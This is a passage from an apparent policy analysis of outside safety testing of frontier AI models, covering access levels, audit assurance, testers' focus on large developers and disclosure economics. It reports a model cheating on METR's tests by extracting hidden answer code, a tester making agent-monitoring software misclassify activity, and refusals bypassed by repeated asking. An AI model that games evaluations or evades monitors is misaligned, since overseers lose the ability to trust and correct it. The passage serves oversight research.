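At Access Level 1, testers can query the model, including versions without safeguards, and read its reasoning. They have at least 20 business days and get limited information about how the developer trained the model. Charnock and colleagues expect such a test to provide only basic assurance, and think it might suit a minor update or a low-risk model. Access Level 2 also lets testers see token probabilities, train the model further on their own data and read a detailed description of the developer's tests. They can then attack the safeguards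 more precisely and better estimate the worst the model could do. Access Level 3 also lets them examine the model's internal calculations, the developer's full test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data, which gives them the best chance of finding abilities that the model conceals.

Charnock and colleagues think that the leading companies could already offer Level 2, but testers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 for only a week, which was too short even for Level 1. The levels are the researchers' interpretation of the European code, which calls for "appropriate" access without explaining what that means in practice.

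The assurance levels apply to audits that examine the company as well as its models. The table summarises them.

| Assurance level | What the auditors do | What they can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Query one system for a few weeks or months and review selected documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and obvious gaps in safeguards | Abilities that need expert prompting, and anything the company hides |
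| AAL-2, moderate | Spend months repeating some of the company's tests, interviewing staff and checking records | Negligence, and selective reporting of favourable results | Problems in systems they did not sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Monitor the company for years with full access to its models | Most concealment, and large training runs that the company did not disclose | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
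| AAL-4, very high | Verify hardware and records continuously, with short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

An AAL-1 audit might conclude that auditors found no evidence in three weeks of queries that a system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. This modest conclusion soon goes out of date. The best outside tests had reached about AAL-1 by January, while AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible.

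More access does not always lead to more confidence. OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards and let METR read the model's raw reasoning. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the software tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. But the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

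When METR counted cheating as failure, it got a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When it counted cheating as success, the estimate rose above 270 hours, far beyond what its tasks can measure. Leaving out the attempts with cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these numbers robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it based that conclusion on other scores that OpenAI had shared and on the general trend in AI capabilities.

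### Conditions for the best-served developers

Only a few developers have regular arrangements with the leading testers, and even their models do not always get excellent tests. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers had far less time with new models than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. It also reported that researchers often shared a single rate-limited endpoint with other testers, so they quickly used up their allowance and could not run large evaluations before release.

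Harder tests are also expensive to build. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that to build a more difficult hacking test, his team would have to buy information about unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed the short windows, limited access and expensive tests to the voluntary system, in which testers have to stay on the companies' "good side".

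Axios did not name the testers who complained of short testing periods or the companies involved, so it is hard to know how common these conditions are. But the accounts are consistent with the week or less that testers had with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. They also mean that a smaller developer may be able to match such tests more easily than it seems. If a famous tester had two days on a shared endpoint, a competent private firm with a month and a helpful-only version of the model could produce stronger evidence.

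METR's Frontier Risk Report, a study of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally, was much deeper. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about the models' abilities, the pace of progress, and how they used and monitored AI themselves. METR organised the evidence into means (which harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether they could get past the safeguards). It used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure, and it studied incidents that the companies had reported to it privately.

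METR then wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its secrets METR could publish. The companies received a draft of the public report a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for its supporters, says that deep access and broad analysis allowed METR to reach a conclusion about risk without the caveats of its earlier projects.

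METR still made concessions to keep its working relationships. It objected to relatively few redactions and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to its main assessment. METR also did not have the same freedom to publish its other work, since OpenAI still required approval of the GPT-5.6 Sol report a month later.

A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to get past the software that monitors the company's AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this an embedded assessment, in which outside testers get much the same access to a developer's systems, staff and documents as an employee, usually in its offices. The researcher found that changing one setting made the software misclassify an agent's activity, so that the monitors were much less likely to check it. A tester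 who could only send questions to the model could not have found this flaw.

METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on controlling AI systems, carried out a second embedded assessment at OpenAI after the break-in at Hugging Face. It was more limited than the first, because they had six days on site, could not query the model involved, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

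The main argument for such visits is that a company can safely show more to people using its own computers in its own building than to people connecting over the internet. Visitors can also ask the staff who built the system about surprising results. But they may pick up trade secrets or discover something that exposes the company to a lawsuit, and hosting them takes up employees' time. Charnock, Williams and colleagues think these problems would be manageable with supervision, waiting periods before testers can join a competitor, and a narrow right to redact secrets. They recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting embedded testers, and Anthropic's has promised an ongoing arrangement.

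If the companies keep these promises, the gap between the best outside scrutiny and what a smaller developer can buy will widen. But many smaller developers do not need that kind of scrutiny. Embedded testers have so far examined large numbers of AI agents at work inside a company, and a firm that fine-tunes one model for lawyers may have few such agents or none. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, an AAL-1 audit reveals little about a company as a whole unless the company does almost nothing besides develop the audited system, which is true of some small developers. For them, a few weeks of testing could cover most of what there is to examine.

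### Whether open weights make testing easier

A tester of a closed model depends on the developer for every query. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, testers can run it on their own machines for as long as they can pay for the computing. They don't have to share an endpoint or finish by a closing date, so a tester with enough hardware can make 300 attempts instead of 30. Testers can also read all of the model's reasoning, train the model to stop refusing, and publish the results without asking anyone. The developer never sees the questions, so it cannot use them to train its next model. Because the downloaded copy does not change, other testers can repeat the work later.

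Open weights also allow the deepest technical methods. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January that white-box techniques had proved most useful on open models for finding harmful behaviour, weaknesses and deliberate underperformance, and that no outside tester had tried them on a closed model. In this respect, outside testers can examine a small company's open-weight model more thoroughly than the most famous closed models.

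The tester has to do more of the work, though. Large models need expensive hardware, and a tester who compresses one to fit cheaper machines, or sets it up incorrectly, may test a weaker model without noticing. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to compare some early results with the developer's published scores and to investigate large differences. The weights also don't come with the developer's own test results or a description of its training data. The tester still needs the developer's help to get those, and to run any test before release.

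An open-weight model also needs a more demanding test. Evidence that its safeguards work is worth little, because users can train them away. The tester has to find out what the model can do without safeguards, and what it could do if someone with bad intentions fine-tuned it. A developer that keeps its weights private and does not let customers fine-tune the model can reasonably treat malicious fine-tuning as a remote danger, unless someone steals the weights.

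## Why testers concentrate on the largest developers

The government institutes and METR have spent most of their time on OpenAI, Anthropic and a few other large companies, perhaps because those companies' models are the most dangerous. Testers may also have too few staff to test other companies' models, or may depend on companies they already know, and smaller developers may not ask to be tested.

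These explanations are compatible, but they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Which models testers would choose | What they would do with more money |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | The most dangerous, whoever makes them | Test the next most dangerous models |
| Capacity | Only a few, chosen on some other ground | Test more developers |
| Relationships | Those of companies that offer access, computing credits and staff time | Test the same companies longer and more often |
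| Demand | Those whose developers ask | Change little until more developers ask |

### Budgets and staff

The American centre, CAISI, receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News. The government hired a director for the centre in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. In November, the head of the centre's parent institute was also its acting director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), summarising a story in The Information, said that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials. They would report to two White House officials whom the Commerce Secretary had invited to help manage the centre.

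Ten million dollars does not buy much testing. Assuming, for illustration, that each employee cost $250,000 a year including overheads, the centre could pay 40 people, with nothing left for computing. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) assumed that some tests would need up to a dozen auditors for a single threat. If each threat needed a dozen, 40 people could examine three threats at a time, with four left to run the organisation.

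Stein and colleagues estimated that a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the United States might need hundreds of auditing staff. They counted the staff who oversee audits in other American industries and scaled the numbers to an AI industry worth $25 billion. The results ranged from fewer than 30 people, based on telecoms devices, to as many as 2,000, based on cybersecurity at nuclear plants. The researchers called these rough first approximations, but they thought advanced AI was closer to nuclear power and aviation than to telecoms.

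Britain is spending much more. In October 2026 the government announced an additional £120 million ($161 million) for the AI Security Institute (AISI), according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is 16 times the American centre's annual allocation. But AISI also researches solutions and funds outside researchers with more than £15 million in grants, so the difference between the two testing budgets is probably smaller than the difference between these totals.

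Money is probably not the main constraint, since AISI has more of it than the American centre but its known partners are almost the same companies. Britain appears to have spent the extra money on testing models in more depth, including building simulated networks that take experts a long time to make. The American centre benefits too, since the two institutes have used one of these networks, The Last Ones, in joint work.

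METR's list of reports gives a rough idea of its capacity. It published nine model evaluations in 2025 but only two between January and September 2026. In 2026 it also carried out two longer exercises on how developers use AI internally. This deeper work leaves METR less time for developers it has never examined.

Testers neglect smaller developers because few people can design the tests, get a model working properly and interpret what it does, not because computing is too expensive. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that one attempt at a simulated attack, with a limit of 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At advertised prices, the same attempt would cost $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

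### Who depends on whom

Many of those people come from the large developers. AISI's staff include former employees of OpenAI and Google, The Star reports. The companies also contribute to public work on AI risks. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in resources for Britain's new AI biosecurity lab, and the government is investing £100 million, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). In the United States, OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the American centre more money and support.

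None of this proves favouritism. Few people outside the leading companies know how to test advanced models, and a biosecurity lab that uses AI needs good AI. A tester that has worked with a company before also has contacts, confidentiality terms and a working connection to its models, so the next test takes less effort. Even a fair-minded tester may therefore keep returning to the same developers.

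Publicity may also draw testers to the largest developers, because a frightening result about a famous model will get far more attention than the same result about an obscure one. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that journalists and social media reward alarming findings about what a new model can do. Such findings can also help a developer by making its product look powerful, and the developer decides which testers get access and which results to feature. The essay dates from around the release of OpenAI's o1 and relies more on argument than on data.

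Risk alone does not easily explain which models METR has reported on. Its published reports cover models from its partners, OpenAI and Anthropic, and a few Chinese models, but none of Google's Gemini models, although Google is also a leading developer. METR could have tested a public Gemini model without Google's help, as it did with DeepSeek's models. It may have done so without publishing a report, but the reports it has published match its partnerships more closely than they match the models' capability.

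The government institutes' choices fit the risk explanation better. AISI chose GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro because they were candidates to be the open-weight model best at hacking. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, and it mentions no help from Moonshot. CAISI had also finished an assessment of GLM-5.2 about three weeks after that model's release.

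The institutes tested Kimi K3 because of its possible risks, but their lack of a relationship with Moonshot helps explain why they tested it less thoroughly than the closed American models. They tested those models with some safeguards switched off, but could run only selected tests on Kimi K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability came from one benchmark with 41 tasks, so it was less certain than their estimates for other models.

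It is harder to tell whether smaller developers want outside tests. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Moonshot measured how well a later model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, could write working attacks on software, and deliberately reduced that ability before publishing the weights. But Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside the company could check its figures before the weights were published. Both companies wanted some testing, but Z.ai chose its own testers and Moonshot did the testing itself.

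A Chinese company has obvious reasons not to invite an American agency to test its models, so these cases are weak evidence about Mistral, Cohere or Reflection. A small company may also not know whom to ask, or may assume the institutes would refuse. Low demand could therefore be both a cause and a result of testers' choices.

### An invented example

Suppose a government institute has 12 team-weeks each quarter and every test takes three, so it can run four tests. It would like to examine eight models, four from large developers (A to D) and four from smaller ones (E to H), and will test each at most once that quarter.

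The institute estimates each model's expected harm, which is the chance of a serious problem multiplied by the damage it would do. These estimates assume nobody has tested the model yet. The institute also assumes that each test has a 50% chance of finding a problem earlier tests missed, and that the developer then fixes it. The first test therefore removes half the expected harm, the second half of what is left, and so on. All the numbers are invented.

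| Model | Expected harm before any tests | Tests so far | Harm the next test would remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 4 | 3.1 |
| B | 90 | 3 | 5.6 |
| C | 80 | 2 | 10 |
| D | 60 | 1 | 15 |
| E | 36 | 0 | 18 |
| F | 24 | 0 | 12 |
| G | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| H | 2 | 0 | 1 |

If the institute ranks the models by expected harm, it tests A, B, C and D and removes about 34 units of harm. With the same staff, it would remove 55 units by testing E, D, F and C, the models where another test would reduce harm the most.

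A first test of G also removes more expected harm than a fifth test of A, even though A started with ten times as much. Let H be the large developer's expected harm before any tests, h the smaller developer's, and d the chance that a test finds a remaining problem. The first test of the smaller developer's model removes hd, and the fifth test of the large developer's model removes H(1 − d)⁴d. The first test is therefore better whenever h is greater than H(1 − d)⁴. That threshold is one-sixteenth of H if d is 50%, and about one-third of H if d is 25%, because the earlier tests would have left more problems to find.

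The example assumes that A has not changed since its last test, but large developers release new models every few months, and an old test may be a poor guide to a new model. Suppose some share of A's 100 units comes from new abilities that the first four tests could not have covered. If that share is 5%, the fifth test of A is worth slightly more than the first test of G. At 15%, A returns to the institute's top four, and at 32% it comes first. If all four large developers had released entirely new models, the institute would do best to test all of them and none of the smaller developers.

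The case for testing a large developer again depends on how much has changed since the last test. Some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has observed came in April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Skipping those models because their predecessors had done well would have been unwise. Testing a large developer for a fifth time after a minor update would be much harder to justify if nobody had examined a strong model from a smaller developer.

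Testing E is also less valuable if its weights are already public, because the test comes too late to fix the downloaded copies. It could still warn people who defend computer systems, but if it prevented only a quarter as much harm, its value would fall from 18 to 4.5 and E would drop out of the top four. This is a reason to test a strong open-weight model before its weights are released, and perhaps not to test it afterward.

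A real institute would not know the numbers in the table, and it would be most uncertain about the models nobody had tested. But it could first run a quick public benchmark on every model, then run the three-week tests only on those that scored well.

### The case for leaving smaller developers untested

The usual defence of concentrating on the largest developers is that smaller developers' models are less capable than the best ones, and that less capable models are less dangerous. If both claims are true, leaving smaller developers' models untested should add little risk.

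The best evidence on the first premise concerns open-weight models, which include some of the strongest models from outside the large companies. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index of general ability to find when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. It scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind, but its developer, Amazon, is a large company.

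The gap depends on the measure. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that when the model became available in October, another index from the same testing company ranked it ahead of Fable 5.1 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions but 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. Developers may have tuned their models to the public questions, intentionally or not. Large developers may also have stronger unreleased models, which would make the true gap wider.

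The research group Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry identified GLM-5.3 as the strongest open-weight model. AISI's estimate in July was four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. CAISI, as the American centre was then called, found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, in overall ability, and Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, in hacking.

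The first premise is therefore true, but the best smaller developers are only months behind. Most smaller developers are probably much further behind, since these estimates cover only the leading open-weight models.

The second premise is weaker, because a model well behind the best can still do serious harm. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3, which was half a year behind the best closed models at hacking, on the Firefox web browser. The model turned fixes that Firefox's developers had published, but not yet delivered to users, into working attacks on six recent versions. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing.

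The developer of a closed model can also monitor how people use it, block dangerous requests and ban users. These safeguards do not work on downloaded copies, and users can train away a model's refusals. AISI's testers got past V4-Pro's occasional refusals of hacking tasks without retraining it, by asking again a few times.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and benefits if customers distrust open-weight models, but other testers have reported similar weaknesses. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability.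 On safety, it didn’t*. The government institutes found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. An unprotected model that is six months behind may therefore be more useful to a criminal than the most capable protected model.

Even a delay of a few months gives defenders time to prepare. Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview only to trusted organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. If they fix those flaws before criminals get a model of similar ability, that model will do less damage. But AISI's estimates suggest that defenders have less time than they used to. Fixes can also help attackers, as in the Firefox result, where the model used them to work out where to attack.

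Even when a model is dangerous, how much a test matters depends on what it would change. A company that adapts a weak model for legal work is unlikely to have created a new dangerous ability, so a government team would achieve little by spending three weeks testing it. Testing a model from a developer close to the leaders could achieve more, especially if the developer is about to publish the weights. The results could lead the developer to delay the release, train out a dangerous ability or warn the makers of vulnerable software.

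The institutes examined Kimi K3 quickly, so they evidently do not regard all smaller developers as harmless. But their tests often come late. The American centre published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, weeks after Z.ai had released the weights. The argument for concentrating on the largest developers holds for most small companies, but not for the few whose models come close to the best, where an early test would matter most.

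### How to tell risk from relationships

The developers with the most capable models usually also have the longest relationships with testers, so a list of tests on their models cannot show whether testers chose them for capability or familiarity. Separating the two explanations requires cases where a developer has a highly capable model but little history with testers, or the reverse.

Testers who choose by risk would test a strong model from an unfamiliar company before a minor update from a familiar one, while testers who choose by relationship would do the reverse. The American centre could go a long way towards showing how it chooses by publishing the model, date and reason for each of its evaluations. Researchers could then check whether a model's scores or its developer's earlier contact with the centre better predicted a test. They would need scores from before the centre chose the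 model, because a test may itself reveal that a model is dangerous.

A break between a tester and a developer would also help show how testers choose models. If AISI chooses by risk, it should have tested Mythos 5.1 soon after the launch, as it does with strong Chinese models, even though Anthropic had reportedly withheld the model until then. If METR lost its free use of a company's models, it would face a similar choice between paying to continue and switching to a developer that offered better terms.

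If AISI spends a good part of Britain's extra £120 million on evaluations, its choices could also help show why it has concentrated on the largest developers. Testing more of the strong smaller developers would suggest that a staff shortage had held it back. Longer tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models would be harder to interpret, because those companies' newest models may still be the most dangerous. To rule out a lack of demand, AISI would also have to say how many smaller developers had applied and how many it had turned away.

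## Whether being tested earns trust that untested developers cannot get

Whatever the reason testers favour the largest developers, the others may lose trust because of it. The argument has four steps:

1. Buyers cannot see for themselves whether a model is safe.
2. A good result from a recognised tester is evidence that it is.
3. Only some developers can get such a test.
4. Buyers will therefore trust some developers more than others that are just as safe.

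*Frontier AI Auditing* supports the first step. Many facts relevant to a model's safety are confidential and require expertise to interpret. A careless developer can make the same safety claims as a careful one while spending less on safety. If buyers cannot tell the two apart, the careful developer gets nothing for its extra spending, a problem economists call adverse selection.

The second step depends on how good the test is. The third is true of government tests and METR's, though outsiders don't know how many developers have asked for one. The fourth depends on whether buyers ignore a developer's lack of a test result or take it as a warning.

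### When silence counts as bad news

Economists have studied this question since around 1980. *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026) credits Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981), among others, with a result called unravelling. For example, ten developers have test scores from 1 to 10. Each can publish its true score for free, and buyers know that each has one. If nobody publishes, buyers assume the average, 5.5, so the developer with a 10 gains by publishing. The average of the other nine is then 5, so the developer with a 9 gains too. This continues until only the developer with a 1 has nothing to gain, and buyers can work out its score from its silence.

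According to *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), unravelling requires that sellers lose nothing by publishing and that buyers know the seller has the evidence. If publishing means a large loss, sellers with mediocre results keep quiet because a slightly better reputation doesn't make up for it. An AI developer that publishes a test may face such a loss, since it may have to reveal trade secrets or details that help attackers. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) lists another obstacle, which is that naive buyers may not infer bad results from a seller's silence.

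The second condition matters most for unequal testing. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would change the firm's share price but not its earnings. Dye's explanation was that investors cannot be sure the manager has a forecast, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with no news.

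Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed the idea and described how investors might discover that a manager had withheld information. If investors learn bad news elsewhere and the manager then publishes figures that make it look less bad, the manager probably had the figures all along. Similarly, an AI developer that answered an alarming press report with a six-month-old test would reveal that it had withheld the result.

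A common theme of later models, according to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), is that unravelling fails when buyers are unsure how much evidence a seller has and the seller cannot prove that it has none. A small AI developer is in this position. It can explain that no recognised tester would examine its model, but a developer that had failed a test could say the same.

A version of Dye's model with simple numbers shows who gets hurt. Suppose safety scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a share q of developers have been tested and know their scores. A tested developer publishes if its score is higher than the score buyers assume for a silent one. The cutoff, t, must therefore equal the average score of all silent developers. Untested developers average ½, and those hiding a result have scores between 0 and t, so

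t = [(1 − q)/2 + qt²/2] / [(1 − q) + qt]

and the solution is t = [√(1 − q) − (1 − q)]/q.

If half of developers have been tested, t is 0.41. Buyers then assume a score of 0.41 for every silent developer, including an untested one whose true score is 0.9. About 29% of the silent developers are hiding a result. If 90% have been tested, t falls to 0.24, and 68% of the silent developers are hiding a result. Buyers are then right to suspect most silent developers, but they also assume a score of 0.24 for a safe developer that could not get a test.

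### The size of the penalty

The penalty is easier to see if a model is either safe or unsafe. Let p be the share of developers whose models are safe, and q the chance that a developer can get tested, whether or not its model is safe. Suppose that tests are always right, that every developer with access gets tested, and that developers publish only good results. The silent developers are then the safe ones without access, a share p(1 − q) of the total, and all the unsafe ones, a share 1 − p. So

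P(safe | no result) = p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)].

Suppose 80 of 100 developers have safe models. If half can get tested, 40 safe developers publish good results. The other 40 stay silent along with the 20 unsafe ones, so a silent developer has a 67% chance of being safe (40 of 60). If 90% can get tested, only 8 safe developers stay silent with the 20 unsafe ones, and the chance drops to 29%. As testing spreads, fewer safe developers are left out, but buyers trust each of them less.

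Real tests are sometimes wrong, which reduces the penalty. The right-hand column below uses a pass rate of 90% for safe models and 30% for unsafe ones. All these numbers are invented.

| Developers who can get tested | Chance a silent developer is safe, perfect test | Chance a silent developer is safe, imperfect test |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% |
| 50% | 67% | 72% |
| 90% | 29% | 51% |
| 100% | 0% | 36% |

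With the imperfect test, a published pass raises the chance that a model is safe from 80% to 92%, instead of to 100%.

If buyers instead know which developers had no access, they no longer find those developers' silence suspicious, because those developers had nothing to publish. Buyers' estimate that their models are safe returns to 80%. A developer that passed a perfect test is still ahead, since buyers know its model is safe, but where 90% of developers have access, the gap shrinks from 71 percentage points to 20. Most of the original gap in that case exists because buyers don't know who could have been tested. A public list would tell them, and would cost far less than testing everybody.

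The list would also put pressure on developers that do have access. In Dye's later model, from *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, some investors can find out whether a firm has information. The more likely they are to find out, the worse the news a firm is willing to publish, because silence protects it less.

Some of this information is already public in NIST's announcements and METR's list of reports, but neither organisation publishes the names of developers it has refused. A letter from a government institute confirming that it had turned a developer away for lack of staff would be of some help to that developer, but it would not rule out a bad result in a private firm's tests.

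Developers that fail testing also benefit when buyers don't know who had access to it. In the example where half of developers can get tested, 10 of the 20 unsafe ones fail and don't publish the result. If buyers knew who had access, they would treat the silence of those 10 as proof of failure. Since they don't know, they give every silent developer the same 67% chance of being safe. That figure is so high only because 40 safe developers without access are also silent.

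OpenAI and Anthropic cannot hide bad results as easily, because buyers know they can get tested. But buyers rarely know which testers saw which version, so these developers could still hide a result for one model. A missing result may mean that the tester was busy, the developer withheld the model, or the test went badly.

Test results also go out of date, because developers keep changing their models. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* covers a similar case, in which sellers have accurate information of different ages. If certifying it costs anything, sellers with fresh information pay and those with stale information stay silent. A small company that can afford one test a year would look untested for much of the year. According to *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps*, a seller with undated evidence may hold back good news and release it later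 so that it looks fresh. A test report should therefore give the date of the test and the exact version of the model.

### Whether buyers care

All of this assumes that buyers pay attention to outside tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives several reasons why they might. An independent audit saves customers from having to investigate a model themselves, which helps organisations without AI experts most. If something later goes wrong, customers can point to the audit as evidence that they took reasonable care. The proposal predicts that audited developers will do better when competing for contracts, particularly with governments and regulated industries.

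These are predictions about buyers, and some of the people making them, including staff of METR, Apollo Research and the product-testing firm UL Solutions, would benefit if they came true. The proposal recommends that governments write auditing requirements into their purchasing rules, which suggests that such requirements were not yet common in January 2026.

Insurance is a more concrete case because insurers have to price the risk. Some exclude harm caused by AI. The AI Underwriting Company, two of whose staff are also among the authors, has proposed a standard that would let insurers distinguish audited models from unaudited ones, so a business that built its product on an audited model could get better terms. This would help the many small companies that adapt a large developer's model, since they could benefit from an audit they didn't pay for, but it would hurt a small company that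 trained its own model and could not get an audit.

Consumer product certification is a precedent. Underwriters Laboratories has long sold safety certification to manufacturers that choose to apply, and this works if people avoid products without a trusted mark. But AI developers cannot buy a test from a government institute the way manufacturers can buy certification.

Developers evidently expect some benefit from outside testing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading developers, writes that outside assessments may help "build confidence in safety claims". It also admits that the lack of technical standards makes results hard to compare. If buyers cannot compare results, they may care only whether a famous tester was involved, and a smaller developer can do little about that.

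The behaviour of American companies suggests that many buyers care more about other things than about testing. In November 2026, The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* covered a congressional report on the spread of Chinese open-weight models. Startups and large companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting the models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. The trend continued even though the American centre had published unfavourable results on DeepSeek's security more than a year earlier.

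Some of these buyers need less reassurance than others would. A technology company that downloads a model can run it on its own computers, test it on its own work and keep its data away from the developer. A hospital that buys a finished product over the internet can check much less. The trend also does not show how many companies considered a Chinese model and rejected it, or whether a good result on a government test would have persuaded some of them.

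Whether testing earns a buyer's trust may depend more on the type of test than on the type of buyer. Government institutes look mainly for dangers to the public, such as help with biological weapons. A bank that buys a model to answer customers' questions is no worse off if the model could also help a stranger grow a pathogen, so it has little commercial reason to pay more for one that can't. It has a much stronger reason to care whether an outsider can trick the model into revealing account details, or whether an agent will delete the bank's files. A developer that publishes good evidence on those points might win the bank's business without government testing.

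Governments are important customers, and a good test result might count for more with them because their job is to protect the public. But they may decide based on where a model comes from instead. The two House committee chairs behind the November report recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Such a rule would exclude a Chinese developer's models however well they tested, and it would not affect an untested developer from Canada or France.

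The credibility argument is therefore strongest for smaller developers that sell to governments, to regulated industries or to businesses that need insurance, and weakest for those that offer cheap downloadable models to technology companies.

### Tests that embarrass the tested

Being tested can also damage a developer's reputation. Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues, with evidence, that its models pose little danger, and it has asked METR to review parts of them. METR has mostly agreed with the conclusions but criticised the arguments.

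In May, METR (2026) reviewed a section of the February report on whether Anthropic's models could automate research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of the model. METR found the survey too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about overall risk, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had considered only the report's evidence. It agreed only because other evidence had appeared since, including its own tests.

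The October review was harsher. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered Anthropic's claim that its models, as of July, were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. Their best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models were not capable enough and much less because of Anthropic's training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

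On 5 November METR published two more documents. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The other was a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

A developer that nobody has reviewed gets no such criticism, so a smaller rival with a weaker safety programme could look better than Anthropic to a buyer who read only the headlines.

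These reviews show that developers sometimes publish unfavorable results. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review, which was based only on the company's internal risk report. Jurkovic and colleagues wrote that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions while it reviewed their work. Readers have more reason to believe later praise of a company that has let criticism be published, because they know a later review could also have been critical.

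But METR accepted the main conclusion each time, so the reviews Anthropic published were fairly favorable despite their criticism. Nobody has yet seen what Anthropic would do with a review that found a released model too dangerous. If a developer with a veto suppressed such a review, the public might never learn that it existed.

The terms for the November documents still let Anthropic redact non-public information, but they improved on the earlier terms by giving METR the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. Readers could no longer mistake withheld evidence for evidence that never existed. In Dye's model, that mistake protects firms that stay silent.

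Testers discourage people from reading too much into their work, and the British institute refuses to certify any system as safe. Buyers may still treat a test as a certificate. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes a persistent "expectations gap" in financial auditing, where the public believes an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, which is much more than auditors promise.

A similar gap in AI would make the penalty for smaller developers larger than the evidence warrants. If half of developers can get the imperfect test in the table, a pass should put a developer 20 percentage points ahead of one that reports no result, but buyers who wrongly think the test is perfect will put it 33 points ahead. If 90% can get the test, the lead should be 41 points, but these buyers will make it 71. A tester therefore helps untested developers when it states clearly what its test cannot show.

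### Results as publicity
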